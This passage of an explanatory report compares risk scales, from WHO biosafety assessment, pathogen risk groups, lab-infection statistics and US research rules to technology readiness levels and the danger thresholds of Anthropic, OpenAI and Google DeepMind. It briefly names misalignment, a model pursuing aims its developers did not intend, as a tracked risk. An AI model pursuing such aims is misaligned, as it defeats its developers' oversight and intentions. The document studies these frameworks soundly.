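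If health ministries had required level 3 for all work, few hospitals could have tested their own patients. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* puts the number of level 3 laboratories at 1,362 in the United States in 2008 and at several thousand worldwide.

### What WHO changed in 2020

Earlier editions of the WHO manual organised their advice around risk groups and biosafety levels. The fourth edition drops both as the basis for choosing precautions. WHO says it made the change because the old layout had led people to think a pathogen's risk group directly determined the laboratory's biosafety level, when the actual risk also depends on the procedure and the competence of the staff.

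WHO also wanted rules that countries with unreliable electricity and small budgets could follow, and high-containment laboratories are expensive to build and run. It concludes that the best-engineered laboratory is "only as good as its least competent worker", because it had evidence that most recent laboratory infections had come from human factors rather than problems with buildings.

Under the new approach, a laboratory assesses each piece of work by asking how likely an exposure or release is, and how bad the consequences would be. WHO offers this grid as a simplified example:

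| Consequences | Unlikely | Possible | Likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | Medium | High | Very high |
| Moderate | Low | Medium | High |
| Negligible | Very low | Low | Medium |

Work with a very low or low risk needs only the "core requirements", such as hand-washing, training and safe waste disposal. WHO expects these to cover most clinical and diagnostic work. Medium-risk and high-risk work needs "heightened control measures" that match the specific danger, such as a ventilated cabinet for a task that creates airborne droplets. "Maximum containment measures" are for the rare work that carries a very high risk.

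WHO applies the method to an unnamed organism that spreads through the air, infects at a low dose and responds to treatment:

| Work | Initial risk | Precautions | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic test on an inactivated sample | Very low | Core | Very low |
| Preparing a sample for the microscope | Low | Core | Very low |
| Growing the organism to see which antibiotics work | Medium | Heightened | Low |
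| Growing small quantities to identify the strain | High | Heightened | Low to medium |

The initial risk covers four of the five grades even though the organism is the same throughout and its risk group would therefore be the same too, which is a strong argument for the change.

The WHO grid also has a weakness, because it in effect adds two ordinal scores with equal weights. If each row and each column is numbered from 1 to 3, the sum of the two numbers determines the rating in every cell: 2 is "very low", 3 is "low", and so on up to 6. A near-certain mild stomach upset therefore gets the same "medium" rating as a small chance of a severe outbreak. WHO tells users to keep professional judgement in the process, and they would need it to distinguish cases like these.

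The risk-based approach also loses some of the consistency of a fixed list of groups, which gives every laboratory in a country the same starting point. WHO wants assessments to be repeatable, but it lets each organisation decide, within national law, how much risk is acceptable, and it accepts that results may vary considerably between laboratories. *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues, 2023) supports the approach but describes it as hard to put into practice, partly because people differ in how they perceive and tolerate risk.

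### What countries kept, and where their lists differ

The manual doesn't bind governments, and many still use the old scales. EU law on protecting workers assigns pathogens to risk groups and ties those groups to containment levels. In the United States, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's main funder of medical research, publishes its risk groups in an appendix to its guidelines on genetic engineering.

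That may change, because on 19 August 2026 NIH published a draft policy that would replace those guidelines and cover all research with biohazards, whether or not it involves genetic engineering. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) asks whether risk groups are still useful as a baseline for assessing risk, "particularly when agents are being genetically modified", or whether biosafety levels would serve better. The list of risk groups would move from the policy itself to supporting material. Comments closed on 19 October.

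National lists sometimes put the same organism in different groups. Dengue virus and *E. coli* O157:H7, a food-poisoning bacterium that can cause kidney failure, are both in group 2 on the NIH list and group 3 on the EU's. When Blacksell and colleagues sorted 309 laboratory infections by risk group, they labeled 12 of them "RG2/3" because the group depended on the country.

Twelve of the 309 infections is under 4%, but this figure doesn't measure how often the lists disagree, because it depends mostly on which organisms happened to be involved in accidents. More than half of the infections were *Salmonella*. Four risk groups also leave much less room for disagreement than the 101 possible scores in CVSS.

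Some of the differences are reasonable, because countries take into account whether a disease already circulates locally. Two careful committees can therefore put the same virus in different groups. WHO advises countries not to borrow each other's classifications, since doing so could leave them with too few precautions or too many. But a reader who sees only "group 3" can't tell whether the rating reflects the organism or local conditions. Anyone who wanted to use the groups as severity weights would first have to separate the two.

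### Infections and escapes

The longest record is in *Determinants of fatalities and secondary transmission in laboratory pathogen incidents, 1900-2025* (Dhawan, Lim and colleagues, 2026). It covers 1,126 incidents worldwide, including infections, exposures and accidental releases. These led to 81 fatalities and 148 outbreaks (defined as five or more cases).

In *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections*, Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues (2025) found 250 reports covering 712 human infections between 2000 and 2024. Research laboratories had 276 infections and eight deaths, and clinical laboratories had 227 infections and five deaths. Needlestick injuries and poorly used protective equipment were major risk factors in both kinds of laboratory.

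Blacksell and colleagues cover a slightly shorter period, from 2000 to 2021, but give the breakdown by risk group:

| Risk group | Infections | Share of infections | Escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 251 | 81.2% | 3 |
| 2 or 3, depending on the country | 12 | 3.9% | 0 |
| 3 | 39 | 12.6% | 12 |
| 4 | 3 | 1.0% | 1 |
| None assigned | 4 | 1.3% | 0 |

Procedural errors caused 69% of the infections. These included skipping protective equipment, washing hands badly and sniffing a dish of bacteria. Needlestick injuries and spills each caused about 7%, and the source was unknown in 9% of cases.

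A single event can make up a large share of such counts. One *Salmonella* outbreak accounts for more than a third of the 309 infections. It infected 109 people across 38 US states, mainly students in microbiology classes and staff in clinical laboratories, but also some children who lived with someone who worked or studied in a laboratory.

The largest escape was at a vaccine plant in Lanzhou, China, in 2019. The plant used expired disinfectant, and *Brucella* spread from the plant and infected 10,528 people. *Brucella* is a group 3 organism that hardly ever passes from person to person, so a committee that looked at the "spread" criterion would not have expected an outbreak of that size.

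High containment has also failed. The SARS virus escaped from laboratories in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing in 2003 and 2004. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* describes the Taiwanese laboratory as level 4 and the other two as level 3. The Beijing escape led to 11 cases and may have exposed 747 people.

### Why these counts can't validate the groups

In the table, group 2 organisms caused about 80 times as many infections as group 4, probably because far more people handle them. Students practise on *Salmonella*, whereas only 38 level 4 laboratories existed worldwide in 2010–11. The counts therefore don't show that group 2 organisms are more dangerous. Comparing the groups would require the number of infections per person, or per hour of work, but hardly anyone has recorded how many people work with each group. *Improved Biosafety and Biosecurity Measures and/or Strategies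 to Tackle Laboratory-Acquired Infections* describes the same problem in surveys going back decades.

The US register of people with access to the most strictly controlled pathogens and toxins provides one of the few usable denominators for laboratory infection rates. It listed 10,639 people in 2010. Between 2004 and 2010, laboratories reported 639 possible releases and 11 infections, with no deaths and no onward spread. If the workforce stayed about the same size, that is roughly one infection per 7,000 person-years. This rate is reassuring, but there is no comparable figure for group 2.

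Precautions also complicate the comparison, because pathogens in higher risk groups are usually handled under stricter containment, which prevents infections. If the groups were perfectly accurate and the precautions perfectly matched to them, infection rates might be the same in every group. CVSS has the same problem when security teams fix the highest-scoring flaws first.

The reports are patchy. Few countries require laboratories to report accidents, according to Chatham House's *Laboratory accidents and biocontainment breaches*. Blacksell and colleagues think their 309 cases could be a small fraction of the total, and that severe cases are more likely to have been published. During an epidemic, it is also hard to tell whether a technician caught the disease at work or elsewhere. Canada has a national reporting system, and *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021* (El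 Jaouhari, Striha and colleagues, 2022) describes only nine infections in six years, six of them from *Salmonella* and *E. coli*.

Deaths are a better test because they show what happens once precautions have failed, and the risk groups predict them quite well. Dhawan and colleagues (2026) found that the odds of a death were about 32 times as high for group 4 pathogens as for the baseline group. The result is partly circular, since committees put organisms in group 4 because those organisms kill people. Still, the deaths matched the committees' expectations, which was not guaranteed.

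Pathogens in the same risk group can differ greatly in how often they kill. *Neisseria meningitidis* and *Salmonella* Typhimurium are both in group 2, but in Blacksell and colleagues' data, *N. meningitidis* killed three of the seven people it infected and *S.* Typhimurium killed one of 154. The true gap is probably smaller, because seven cases is a tiny sample and fatal cases are more likely to reach a journal. Still, a weight based on the group would treat the two as equal, much as WHO's pesticide classes put paraquat alongside products that killed almost nobody.

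In the 2026 analysis, deaths depended mainly on how virulent the organism was, while outbreaks depended more on what went wrong in the laboratory and who was working there. Dhawan and colleagues recommend assessing severity and transmission separately. The four risk groups combine the two in one number, which can lose a lot of information, as the Lanzhou case shows.

### What listing does to research

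The United States also keeps a list of "select agents", pathogens and toxins that could threaten public health or agriculture if misused. Congress ordered the first version in 1996 because it was worried about how easily people could obtain such organisms. After someone mailed anthrax spores to politicians and journalists in 2001, new laws restricted access to listed agents. *The Impact of Regulations, Safety Considerations and Physical Limitations on Research Progress* describes how some agencies then added stricter rules of their own. Since 2012 the list has had a top tier, "Tier 1", which includes the anthrax bacterium and Ebola virus and carries extra security requirements.

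Such rules could drive scientists away from the organisms that most need study. *Pathogen Security* recounts an argument by the microbiologists Casadevall and Relman that the controls might hold back work on vaccines and treatments, leaving society more vulnerable to biological attack.

Dias and colleagues looked for this effect in 2010, using publication records for two listed pathogens, the anthrax bacterium and Ebola virus. They found that both the number of papers and the number of people writing them rose after the laws of 2001 and 2002. But papers per dollar of US research funding fell, so by that measure the research had become more expensive.

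Neither result isolates the effect of the rules. The government put a lot of new money into biodefence after the anthrax letters, which would have raised output whether or not the rules did harm. Much of that money had to pay for buildings and training before anyone could publish, which would have lowered the number of papers per dollar even if the rules had no effect. The study covers just two organisms, and paper counts leave out projects that scientists decided not to start. The safest reading is that listing didn't stop the research and may have made it considerably less efficient.

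Even with two tiers, working with an organism just above the listing threshold requires background checks and inspections, while working with a slightly milder one requires neither. *Application of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis Techniques for Informing Select Agent Designation* approaches the listing decision by scoring candidates on several criteria, which makes the reasoning easier to inspect but raises the usual question of how to weight them.

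### Species or function

Risk groups and the select-agent list both classify organisms by name. Names are easy to check, so two inspectors will rarely disagree about whether a freezer contains anthrax. But a name is only a rough guide to what an organism can do, and it becomes less reliable as biologists get better at altering organisms. AI evaluators have a similar choice. They can grade a subject, such as virology, or grade what a model's help would let someone achieve.

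The US government asked the National Research Council, which advises it on science, what it would take to regulate by function instead. Regulators would predict an organism's properties from its genetic sequence and base the controls on that prediction. The council's *Sequence-Based Classification of Select Agents* (2010) concluded that an accurate oversight system of this kind was not feasible.

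Predicting an epidemic from a genetic sequence is difficult because there are many steps between the two. Biologists would have to predict the behavior of single molecules, then of pathways, whole organisms, populations and ecosystems. The National Research Council proposed watching for progress at each stage in turn. Since 2010, prediction has improved greatly at the first stage, most visibly for protein shapes. But whether a disease spreads and kills depends on the later stages, including the people it infects and how they live.

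The committee thought two less ambitious schemes were possible. One would use sequences only to decide whether a new or altered genome still counts as a listed organism. This would clarify what the existing list covers without making any claim about what the genome does. The other, a "yellow flag" system, would mark certain sequences as worth a closer look.

The select-agent rules still apply mostly to organisms. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* notes that they cover genetic material that can produce a listed virus or toxin, but that a key limitation is that they stop at whole genomes and leave out separate "sequences of concern".

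### The US policy of July 2026

US research funding policy has moved towards assessing function. In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which suspended federally funded work that might count as "dangerous gain-of-function" research and called for a new policy. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* followed on 20 July 2026. It replaces a 2024 policy and describes itself as a shift from a list-based approach to a risk-based one.

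Research falls under the ban if it meets two conditions. It must aim at, achieve or carry a substantial risk of at least one of seven outcomes:

- making a biological agent more harmful
- weakening immunity or vaccines against it
- making it resist treatment or escape detection
- making it more stable or easier to spread
- changing which hosts or tissues it can infect
- making a population more susceptible to it
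- creating or recreating an eradicated or extinct agent

It must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", such as a surge in hospital admissions that the health system can't handle.

The result can reverse a ranking by risk group. A project that studies Ebola virus as it occurs in nature may meet none of the seven conditions, while one that alters a group 2 bacterium could meet several. If an experiment might produce one of the outcomes but isn't expected to, an independent board has to review it before an agency can fund it.

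The drawback of this approach is vagueness. The policy defines a project as having "potential" if experts would expect the outcome with "non-trivial likelihood", but gives no number. Researchers have to make that forecast about their own work and sign it. This is easier than predicting danger from a sequence alone, because they can draw on what they know about the organism and the experiment, but two honest experts could easily disagree.

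A scientist who answers "yes" faces a risk-benefit assessment and a review meant to take up to 90 days, which is a reason to answer "no". But the board may audit up to a quarter of the "no" answers each year, and a scientist who fails to recognise banned research can lose existing funding and be barred from federal life-science grants for up to five years. A cautious scientist may find it easiest to study something else.

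The immunologist Gigi Gronvall sees the new US policy on high-risk pathogen research as a way to chill all research on infectious disease, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted tighter controls on risky pathogen research, told the same reporters that the policy could prove too lax or too strict in practice. About half of the 40 projects suspended since 2025 concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

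The American Society for Microbiology also objects that the banned categories are too broad and will weaken the country's response to outbreaks, as CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports. The government says in the policy that it doesn't prohibit the development of essential medical products. It's unclear how laboratories should treat the early research those products depend on, which often isn't aimed at a particular product.

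Funding agencies had until mid-November 2026, 120 days, to issue detailed guidance. The earlier suspensions stay in force until the guidance and the review system are in place. The select-agent rules are unchanged, so an American laboratory has to check a list of species before keeping a dangerous organism, but has to predict what the altered organism will be able to do if it wants federal money to alter one. The ban does not cover privately funded research at institutions that take no federal money, and extending it to them would require a new law.

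## Technology readiness levels

A technology readiness level records what engineers have already made work and how realistic the test was. Assigning one doesn't require predicting what an altered virus might do or which flaw an attacker will pick. *Technology Readiness Levels at 40* (Olechowski, Eppinger and Joglekar, 2015) recounts that NASA developed the scale because its researchers disagreed with its mission planners about when a new technology counted as proven.

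Stan Sadin, a researcher at NASA, came up with seven levels in 1974, but according to NASA they had no formal definitions until 1989. The version that spread has nine. Mankins (1995), in *Technology Readiness Levels*, described each one and gave a rough idea of what it costs to reach:

| Level | What the engineers have to show | Where | Cost of reaching the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The basic scientific principles | In published research | Very low |
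| 2 | A possible application, still speculative | On paper | Very low |
| 3 | Analysis and experiments that confirm the key function | Laboratory | Low |
| 4 | The basic parts working together | Laboratory | Probably several times level 3 |
| 5 | A more realistic version of the parts | "Relevant environment", which can be a simulated one | Probably several times level 4 |
| 6 | A representative model or prototype | Relevant environment | Nearly as much as level 7 if the test has to be in space, otherwise a fraction of it |
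| 7 | A prototype at or near full scale | Space | A large fraction of level 8 |
| 8 | The finished system, which has passed its tests | Ground or space | Usually the highest |
| 9 | The finished system, working on real missions | In operation | Less than level 8 |

The US Department of Defense began using the levels in 1999 and required them in all new procurement programmes from 2001. It expects technologies to reach level 4 before a programme starts developing them in earnest, level 6 before it starts building the full system and level 7 before production. The European Union made the levels part of the funding rules for its Horizon 2020 research programme. The wording has barely changed, except that "space" has become "operational environment" for use outside the space sector. DiSSCo, a European project on natural history collections, also uses the scale in its *Technical Readiness Levels*.

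### One radiator from level 3 to level 7

One of Mankins's examples is a radiator made of liquid droplets. A spacecraft has no air around it to carry heat away, so it has to radiate the heat into space, usually from panels. A droplet radiator would spray out hot liquid, let the droplets cool as they fly, and catch them again. Its progress might look like this:

- **Level 3:** The team calculates how much heat the droplets should lose and confirms it in the laboratory with a single nozzle.
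- **Level 4:** A nozzle, a collector and a pump work together on a bench. The assembly can be crude.
- **Level 5:** A better-built version works in a vacuum chamber, with lamps in place of the sun.
- **Level 6:** A small working model flies on a spacecraft.
- **Level 7:** A prototype of about the final size works in space.

Mankins requires a space flight for the droplet radiator to reach level 6 because weightlessness, vacuum and temperature together determine whether it works. The droplets would still fall in a chamber on Earth. If gravity did not affect the technology, a prototype could reach level 6 in the chamber.

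A technology's readiness level depends mostly on the test environment. The official definitions of levels 4 and 5 both describe the object as a "component and/or breadboard" (a breadboard is a rough assembly of parts) and differ only in the setting. Knowing that a radiator "works" is of little use without knowing whether it worked on a bench, in a chamber or in orbit.

A technology can also go down the scale. Under NASA's later guidance, a component is at level 9 only if an identical unit has worked in an identical configuration and environment. If the configuration is new, the component starts at level 5. After ten missions, the same valve can drop from level 9 to level 5 because the next spacecraft connects it differently.

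NASA's staff don't all apply the levels consistently. One told Olechowski and colleagues that the agency was still considering whether a level 9 vehicle drops to a lower level when engineers replace one part with a less mature one, although the written guidance suggests that it does.

### Cost and delay in weapons programmes

The best evidence that the levels predict anything comes from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2007) covers 62 weapons programmes worth more than $950 billion. GAO counted a programme as mature if all its critical technologies had worked in a realistic environment, which is about level 7, by the time it began developing the full system. Only 16% of programmes met that standard, and they did much better than the rest:

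| Change from the first full estimate | Mature at the start | Immature at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Development cost, weighted by programme size | +2.6% | +32.3% |
| Development cost, simple average | +7% | +56% |
| Cost per unit, weighted by programme size | Under +1% | +30% |
| Cost per unit, simple average | +21% | +31% |
| Delay | Under 1 month | Over 20 months |

GAO's headline figures are weighted averages, which count expensive programmes more heavily. With the simple averages, which are in a footnote, the gap in unit cost is much smaller. The gap in development cost is large by either measure.

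The Department of Defense's standard was lower, at about level 6. About 32% of programmes met it, and their development costs grew by 8.4%. That group includes the programmes that met GAO's stricter standard, so those that reached level 6 but not level 7 must have averaged more than 8.4%. Cost growth fell as the starting level rose, as we would expect if the scale is useful.

GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2006) had reported a similar pattern a year earlier. Development costs rose 4.8% for programmes that began with mature technologies and 34.9% for those that began with immature ones. But many of the same programmes appear in both reports, so the earlier result adds little independent evidence.

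GAO called the link between knowledge and cost "real and predictable". The link may well be real, but a comparison of averages can't show how much of it comes from maturity. A programme that fits a proven radar to an existing aircraft starts with mature technology, but it is also easier than inventing a new kind of aircraft. A manager who insists on mature technology may also be careful about everything else. Many of the programmes were unfinished, so their costs were the latest estimates. And 16% of 62 is only about ten programmes, so one or two could move the averages a long way.

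Olechowski and colleagues cite a study of 37 weapons systems, which found that guidance on technology maturity had a statistically significant effect on how late the systems ran. They also cite a study that found no significant correlation between holding a formal readiness assessment and how well a programme did. These results are compatible, since holding an assessment doesn't make a technology more mature.

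The Pentagon has had these figures for two decades and still starts programmes before their technologies are mature. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) looked at a fast-track route meant to take no more than five years. Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of 40 programmes entered it with immature technologies. Many were below level 6, and some were below level 3, according to Army Times' *Pentagon's top new weapons programs are 12 years behind schedule* (2026). Seven of the eight programmes GAO reviewed that are now on the route, including a hypersonic cruise missile, still have immature technologies.

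The levels gave a warning in these cases, but the department's policy did not clearly require anyone to act on it. GAO has recommended that fast-track programmes either start with mature technologies or develop the immature ones separately, and the department has agreed.

### What the users complain about

Olechowski and colleagues interviewed people at seven organisations, including NASA, BP, the aircraft maker Bombardier and the hardware side of Google. They identified 15 problems.

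One problem is optimism. The person who knows a complex technology best is often its developer, so developers often have to grade their own work. They may want money for the next stage, want to avoid scrutiny, or have spent years on the technology. An engineering manager at the tractor company John Deere said that when levels affect which technology gets chosen, "the person who favors the technology" inevitably gives it a higher level than everyone else.

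The definitions also don't specify the tests. At Bombardier, reviewers who have read the same definition argue about whether it requires a physical test or just a simulation. The phrase "relevant environment" is open to this kind of dispute because someone has to decide which features of the real setting are relevant. The droplet radiator's developers could drop their model down a tall shaft, get a few seconds of weightlessness and claim level 6. Mankins would presumably reject that claim, but the one-line definition doesn't rule it out. The power company Alstom uses at least three versions of the scale across its divisions, perhaps because each division wanted wording that suited its own equipment.

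These anecdotes show that graders disagree, but not how often or by how much, so they can't be compared with the repeat ratings that Wunder and colleagues collected for CVSS.

A level also doesn't show how hard the next one will be to reach. BP's engineers usually give a system the level of its least mature part. One BP manager gave the example of a blowout preventer, the device that seals an oil well in an emergency. If it needs new valves that nobody has tested under the sea, the valves are at level 3, so the whole preventer is too, which alarms management. But the engineers could test the valves in a pressure chamber and bring them to level 5 very quickly. Another part at level 3 might need years of research, but it would look the same in a list of levels.

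To find out which of the 15 problems mattered most, Tomaschek, Olechowski and colleagues (2016), in *A Survey of Technology Readiness Level Users*, sent a questionnaire to about 5,400 systems engineers and also advertised it online. They got 167 usable replies, and 113 of the respondents completed the ranking. These 113 each saw 15 sets of five problems and picked the most and least critical in every set, so each person saw each problem five times.

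| Problem | Times picked as most critical | Times picked as least critical | Rank of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The levels grade parts separately, but the parts have to work together | 237 | 30 | 1 |
| Nobody grades the connections between parts | 193 | 27 | 2 |
| It's unclear what happens to the level when a part or the setting changes | 188 | 41 | 3 |
| There is no measure for the system as a whole | 135 | 35 | 4 |
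| Grading is subjective | 123 | 106 | 9 |

The top four all arise when engineers combine technologies or move them. NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter is the usual example. Engineers had evaluated two of its technologies separately, but one used metric units and the other English units, and the mismatch contributed to the loss of the spacecraft.

Subjectivity ranked only ninth, with opinion almost evenly split. It may be a minor problem, or people who assign levels may not notice their own optimism. About two thirds of the respondents held leadership positions, and 75 of the 167 said their organisation used the levels because a customer required it, so at least some would have been grading their own work for a paying customer.

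### Multiplying the levels

In *A Systems Approach to Expanding the Technology Readiness Level within Defense Acquisition*, Sauser, Ramirez-Marquez and colleagues (2009) tried to solve the integration problem with a second scale and matrix algebra. The scale, called the integration readiness level, grades the connection between two technologies from 1, where engineers have only identified an interface, to 9, where the connection has worked on real missions.

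The second scale seems sensible. When researchers applied it to past failures, including the Mars Climate Orbiter and the Ariane 5 rocket, they found low levels of integration that would have deserved attention. They already knew what had gone wrong, so this is a reasonable start but not strong evidence.

The trouble begins when they combine the two scales into a System Readiness Level. They divide every level by 9, so that all the values lie between 0 and 1. Then, for each technology *i*:

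*R*(*i*) = [Σ *L*(*i*, *j*) × *T*(*j*)] ÷ *n*(*i*)

Here *T*(*j*) is the readiness of technology *j*, and *L*(*i*, *j*) is the integration level between *i* and *j*, which is 0 if they have no connection and 1 if they are the same technology. *n*(*i*) is the number of connections *i* has, including the one to itself. The system's score is the average of the *R*(*i*). A score from 0.40 to 0.59 means the project belongs in the technology development phase, and a score from 0.60 to 0.79 means it is ready to develop and demonstrate the full system.

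Kujawski (2010), in *The trouble with the System Readiness Level (SRL) index*, tested the formula on a system with three parts. Part A is at level 9, and parts B and C are both at level 6. The connection between A and B is at level 1 and the one between B and C is at level 7. The first two rows of scores below are Kujawski's, and the last follows from the same formula:

| | A | B | C | System |
|---|---|---|---|---|
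| Readiness of the part alone | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 | – |
| Score with no connection between A and C | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| Score with a level 9 connection between A and C | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| The same, if the engineers overlook the connection between A and B | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

In the third row, a connection to a mature part raises part C's score to 0.73, although its own readiness is only 0.67. The last row shows a worse problem, because a team that forgot to list the connection between A and B, the least developed element of the system, would see the score rise from 0.58 to 0.72 and the project move into the next phase.

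Kujawski's basic objection is that both scales are ordinal. Dividing by 9 treats level 6 as two thirds of the way to readiness, which nobody has shown. *Analysis and Critique of the System Readiness Level* (Kujawski, 2013) calls the matrix operations "meaningless" and the result potentially misleading, and says several major defence programmes adopted the index without adequate scrutiny. The 2010 slides are blunter and invite anyone who funded, published or used the index to admit they had "been duped".

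Sauser and colleagues have a partial answer. They warn against judging a system by the single number and recommend looking at the spread of scores across its parts. In their example, a naval system with 20 technologies and made-up levels scores 0.76, but one technology at level 9 scores only 0.58 because both of its connections are weak. It is useful to know about those weak connections, but a manager could find them in a list without multiplying anything. Sauser also told Kujawski in an email that the index had been working well for all their customers.

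The index's arithmetic is arbitrary. In an early version, two technologies with no connection received a 9, the same value as a perfect connection. Sauser and colleagues changed this to 0 after finding that the 9s raised the scores.

Kujawski suggests two replacements. One is a table that counts how many parts and connections are at each level. The other is to report the lowest readiness level and the lowest integration level, which are 6 and 1 for the three-part system. The manager can see straight away from the 1 where to look. But the lowest level isn't always the biggest problem, as BP's valves show. Kujawski also accepts that neither measure estimates the cost or time of the next stage.

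Engineers at John Deere considered using the System Readiness Level for one project but gave up. One of them told Olechowski and colleagues, "We started working on the math and it didn't work."

### How far apart the levels are

One way to handle the unknown distances between levels is to estimate them. Conrow (2011), in *Estimating Technology Readiness Level Coefficients*, did this with the analytic hierarchy process, which turns judgments about pairs of items into numbers. Conrow aimed to produce coefficients that people could use in calculations without the errors that come from averaging the raw levels.

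Fahimian and Behdinan later calculated coefficients for seven NASA aeronautics technologies, this time using a measurable criterion. In *On characterization of technology readiness level coefficients for design*, they report that progress from one level to the next varies, which they consider realistic.

According to Mankins's notes on cost, level 4 probably costs several times as much to reach as level 3, and level 5 several times as much as level 4. If "several" means three, level 5 costs nine times as much as level 3, although it is only two steps higher. The pattern reverses at the top of the scale, where level 9 costs less than level 8.

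Estimated distances are better than assuming that every step is equal, but they have problems too. People still argue about the analytic hierarchy process, partly because adding or removing one option can change the order of the others. There may also be no single set of coefficients that works for every technology. Kujawski points out that the effort of taking a sensor from level 5 to level 7 has no relation to the effort of doing the same for a power system. If so, no single coefficient would be right for both.

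### Versions for AI

Martínez-Plumed and colleagues kept NASA's nine levels for AI but plotted them against generality, the range of tasks or conditions the technology has to handle. As *RAIL* (2026) explains, they showed that a statement about an AI technology's readiness means little unless it specifies how general the technology has to be. A program that translates weather bulletins between two languages could have been at level 9 while translation of any text between any two languages was still at the laboratory stage. Their charts predate ChatGPT, so the levels they assigned are out of date, but adding a second axis is still a good idea.

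Lavin and colleagues wrote a version for machine-learning systems that lets a team send a system back to an earlier level when it finds a problem. Eljasik-Swoboda and colleagues split readiness into dimensions, including how clearly the task is specified, how mature the algorithm is, and whether the necessary data exist and are legal to use. The overall level is the lowest level on any dimension, much as in Kujawski's alternative, so an excellent algorithm trained on data that the company has no right to use isn't ready.

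*RAIL* merges the three approaches into one ordinal scale. Its explicit rules about evidence let a person or a language model assign a level reproducibly from a description of an AI project. This should reduce the arguments over definitions that Bombardier's reviewers have. It does less to correct for optimism, because a project's own developers usually write the description, and two graders who follow the same rules will assign the same inflated level to an optimistic description.

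For military AI, *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) argues that the traditional levels give an incomplete picture of whether a system is ready to deploy. It focuses on systems that learn from data, such as software that recognises targets in images. Suppose such software reaches level 9 by working on real missions in a desert and is then moved, unchanged, to a snowy forest. The images there look nothing like the ones it learned from, so its level 9 rating does not show how well it will perform. NASA's rule about identical environments covers this case, but applied strictly, it would also require regrading the system after changes as small as new paint on enemy tanks.

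## Danger scales for AI that borrow from these systems

Readiness levels grade whether a technology works. AI developers have written most of the scales that grade how much harm a model could do. They borrowed first from biosafety and, a few years later, from software security.

### Anthropic's AI Safety Levels

When Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, it loosely modelled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) on biosafety levels:

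| Level | Models that belonged there under the 2023 policy |
|---|---|
| ASL-1 | No meaningful risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program |
| ASL-2 | Early signs of dangerous abilities, but too unreliable to be useful or no better than a search engine |
| ASL-3 | A substantially higher risk of catastrophic misuse than a search engine or textbook creates, or some ability to act autonomously |
| ASL-4 and above | Anthropic left these for later |

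Each level also set the precautions Anthropic would take, so one number described both the model and its safeguards. WHO had dropped the equivalent link between pathogens and safeguards three years earlier.

In October 2024, Anthropic separated capability thresholds, which describe what a model can do, from AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which describe sets of safeguards against theft and misuse. One threshold was the ability to significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon. A model that crossed it needed ASL-3 safeguards.

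In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold requiring them, though it hadn't established that it had. The ASL-3 label reflected a decision about precautions rather than a finding about how dangerous Opus 4 was. An evaluator who used ASLs as danger grades would give Opus 4 extra weight for an ability that nobody had confirmed.

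Version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, relies less on fixed levels. It separates the safeguards Anthropic will adopt on its own from those it thinks the whole industry would need. Anthropic also publishes risk reports, in which it explains in prose how dangerous it thinks its models are with their safeguards in place. The reports give no grade that a reader could compare with another company's. The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), an assessment of the main developers by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, calls Anthropic's framework comparatively detailed and credits its commitments to third-party audits. It also recommends that Anthropic reverse changes it made in version 3.0.

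### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's thresholds

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, graded each model on a scale of low, medium, high and critical, once without safeguards and once with them. OpenAI could release a model only if its grade with safeguards was medium or lower.

Version 2, from April 2025, grades only the model. A "High" model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a "Critical" one could create unprecedented routes. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An internal committee then reviews whether the safeguards are good enough for release, but doesn't grade them.

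The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) lists three areas that OpenAI tracks in this way: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. Other areas, including nuclear and radiological weapons, are "research categories" for further work. OpenAI released GPT-5 with a rating of High for biology and chemistry. GPT-5's safeguards included training to refuse dangerous requests, real-time monitoring and action against users' accounts, according to the institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025). GPT-5 was still rated High with these safeguards in place, so OpenAI's levels grade hazard.

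Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels. They cover CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, AI research and misalignment, which means a model pursuing aims its developers didn't intend. Version 3.1 also has a second type, Tracked Capability Levels. Staff assess a model's "inherent" risk, apply safeguards, then assess the "residual" risk and decide whether to accept it. The framework deals with security and deployment separately, which makes sense because monitoring customers' conversations doesn't stop someone who has stolen the model from misusing it.

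| Scheme | What the level grades | How the safeguards come in |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Model and safeguards together | Each level has its own set |
| Anthropic, from October 2024 | Safeguards | Separate thresholds for the model determine which set it needs |
| Anthropic, version 3.0 | Neither, for the most part | A written report weighs them against the model's abilities |
| OpenAI, 2023 | The model, with and without safeguards | The second grade decides release |
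| OpenAI, version 2 | The model | A committee decides whether they are sufficient |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | The model | Staff judge the risk that remains |

Most other developers have followed the same plan. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compares twelve companies' policies and finds that they commonly include capability thresholds, protection against theft and controls on use.

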